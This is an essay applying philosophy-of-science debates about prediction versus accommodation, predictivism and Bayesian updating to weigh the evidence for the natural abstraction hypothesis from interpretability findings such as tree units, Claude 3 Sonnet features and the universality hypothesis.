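Philosophers disagree about whether evidence confirms a theory more strongly if it is discovered after the theory is proposed. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, lists Leibniz, Huygens, Peirce and Popper among those who have held that it does. Others deny that timing matters in itself. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, find "considerable disagreement" about how much successful predictions are worth.

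Philosophers now usually define prediction and accommodation by how someone built the hypothesis rather than by date. According to *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025), a hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. For example, astronomers knew about an irregularity in Mercury's orbit well before general relativity, but philosophers often count it as a prediction of the theory because Einstein apparently didn't use it to construct the theory.

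By this definition, the theory accommodates the tree units because Wentworth started from findings like them, not just because they came first. The shared features found in 2015 are harder to classify. *Alignment By Default* doesn't discuss that experiment, but it relies on the general observation that simple embeddings appear in various networks, so calling the 2015 result a prediction would be generous.

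The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes Maher's thought experiment about why predictions seem to count for more. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down 100 results before the first toss, with heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. Both predict heads for the final toss, but the second person is much more believable. The chance of guessing 99 fair tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so that person probably has some reliable method.

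In this example, the successful prediction matters because it is a sign of a reliable method. Philosophers call this view weak predictivism. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest a different underlying factor, which is overfitting. Someone who builds a theory to fit known data, which is called accommodation, may fit accidental features of the data as well as real patterns. Hitchcock and Sober raise the possibility that accommodation is a faulty method only when it doesn't guard against this.

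Strong predictivism, the view that prediction is better in itself even when all else is equal, is hard to defend. Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent reason for it, and that this reason provides the extra support. A lucky guess therefore gains no support from having come first. Colin Howson gave an example in which accommodation clearly provides support. Suppose we draw 1,000 tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and 600 are black. The hypothesis that about 60% of the tickets are black is well supported, even though we built it from those draws.

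Dellsén argues that accommodation can have an advantage over prediction, because a scientist can't have faked or altered data to fit a hypothesis that didn't yet exist. A milder version of this argument applies here. A researcher who expects to find human concepts today may be too quick to give an ambiguous feature a human label, but Bau and colleagues could not have chosen their tree units in 2018 to please supporters of natural abstraction.

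The tree units still count as evidence, but they can't show that abstraction theory is a reliable way to find out what networks contain, because Wentworth already knew the answer. Terms like "simple" and "approximately the same" are also loose enough to fit many possible results. Overfitting is a smaller concern because the explanation is simple and fits only a few facts.

### How far should a finding move us?

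Bayes' rule helps to separate timing from strength of evidence. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance. They then learn of a finding that had a 90% chance of appearing if the theory is true and an 80% chance if it is false. Their new probability is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

If the finding had only a 20% chance of appearing when the theory is false, the result is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

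The theory predicts both findings equally well, but the first changes confidence in the theory by 3 percentage points and the second by 32. The difference comes entirely from how surprising each finding would be without the theory, and the calculation doesn't use the date of either finding.

The same numbers show why double counting is a mistake. If someone has reached 82% and then treats the same finding as new evidence, the formula raises their confidence to 95%, even though they have learned nothing new.

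The formula gives no weight to old evidence such as the tree units, because everyone now knows about them and their probability is 1 whether or not the theory is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howson's solution is to use the probabilities of someone who doesn't yet know the evidence. For the tree units, we could use the probabilities a researcher would have given them before anyone looked inside an image generator.

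No one has measured the probability of any of these findings, but the rival explanations give some guidance. If ordinary training turns concepts into directions whether or not they are natural, linear features are about equally likely whether the theory is true or false, and someone who gave the theory a 50% chance beforehand should still give it 50%. Because language models learn from shared human data, they are also fairly likely to share human concepts even if the theory is false, so those findings are closer to the 80% case than the 20% case.

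Many weak findings can add up if they are independent. Ten independent findings, each 90% likely if the theory is true and 80% likely if it is false, would raise someone's confidence in the theory from 50% to 76%. But ten studies of language models trained on similar human text are not independent. If the text explains one result, it probably explains several others, and the combined evidence could be little stronger than a single finding.

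### New tests of an older claim

Supporters have a good reply to the charge of double counting. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth wrote that we should expect real systems with strong predictive power to use natural abstractions for the foreseeable future, a claim that covers far more than the networks researchers had examined by then. Researchers later found recognisable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a match between Pythia and Mamba, and similar representations in models of molecules. Wentworth couldn't have designed the claim to fit these findings, so they count as predicted on either definition.

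The later findings were also uncertain in advance. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that researchers disagreed about whether networks contained meaningful features. Many were deeply sceptical, and some thought that image networks mainly detected texture. Anyone with these doubts should have been surprised when a feature in a commercial language model responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs.

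This reply answers the charge for the later findings. Natural abstraction may not deserve the credit, though, because the universality hypothesis also predicted similar features across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues had published that hypothesis five months earlier, basing it on what they saw in networks rather than on a theory of abstraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one proposal under which a prediction is novel only if the best available rival theory doesn't also make it. By that standard, the shared features counted against the sceptics but didn't favour natural abstraction over universality.

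Wentworth's supporters could answer that the two ideas aren't rivals, because natural abstraction explains the pattern that universality describes. That is reasonable, but the explanation needs its own evidence. It implies that networks should share the features that summarise what matters far away, and should differ more in their other features. The later studies found many shared features but did not test whether they were the ones the theory predicts.
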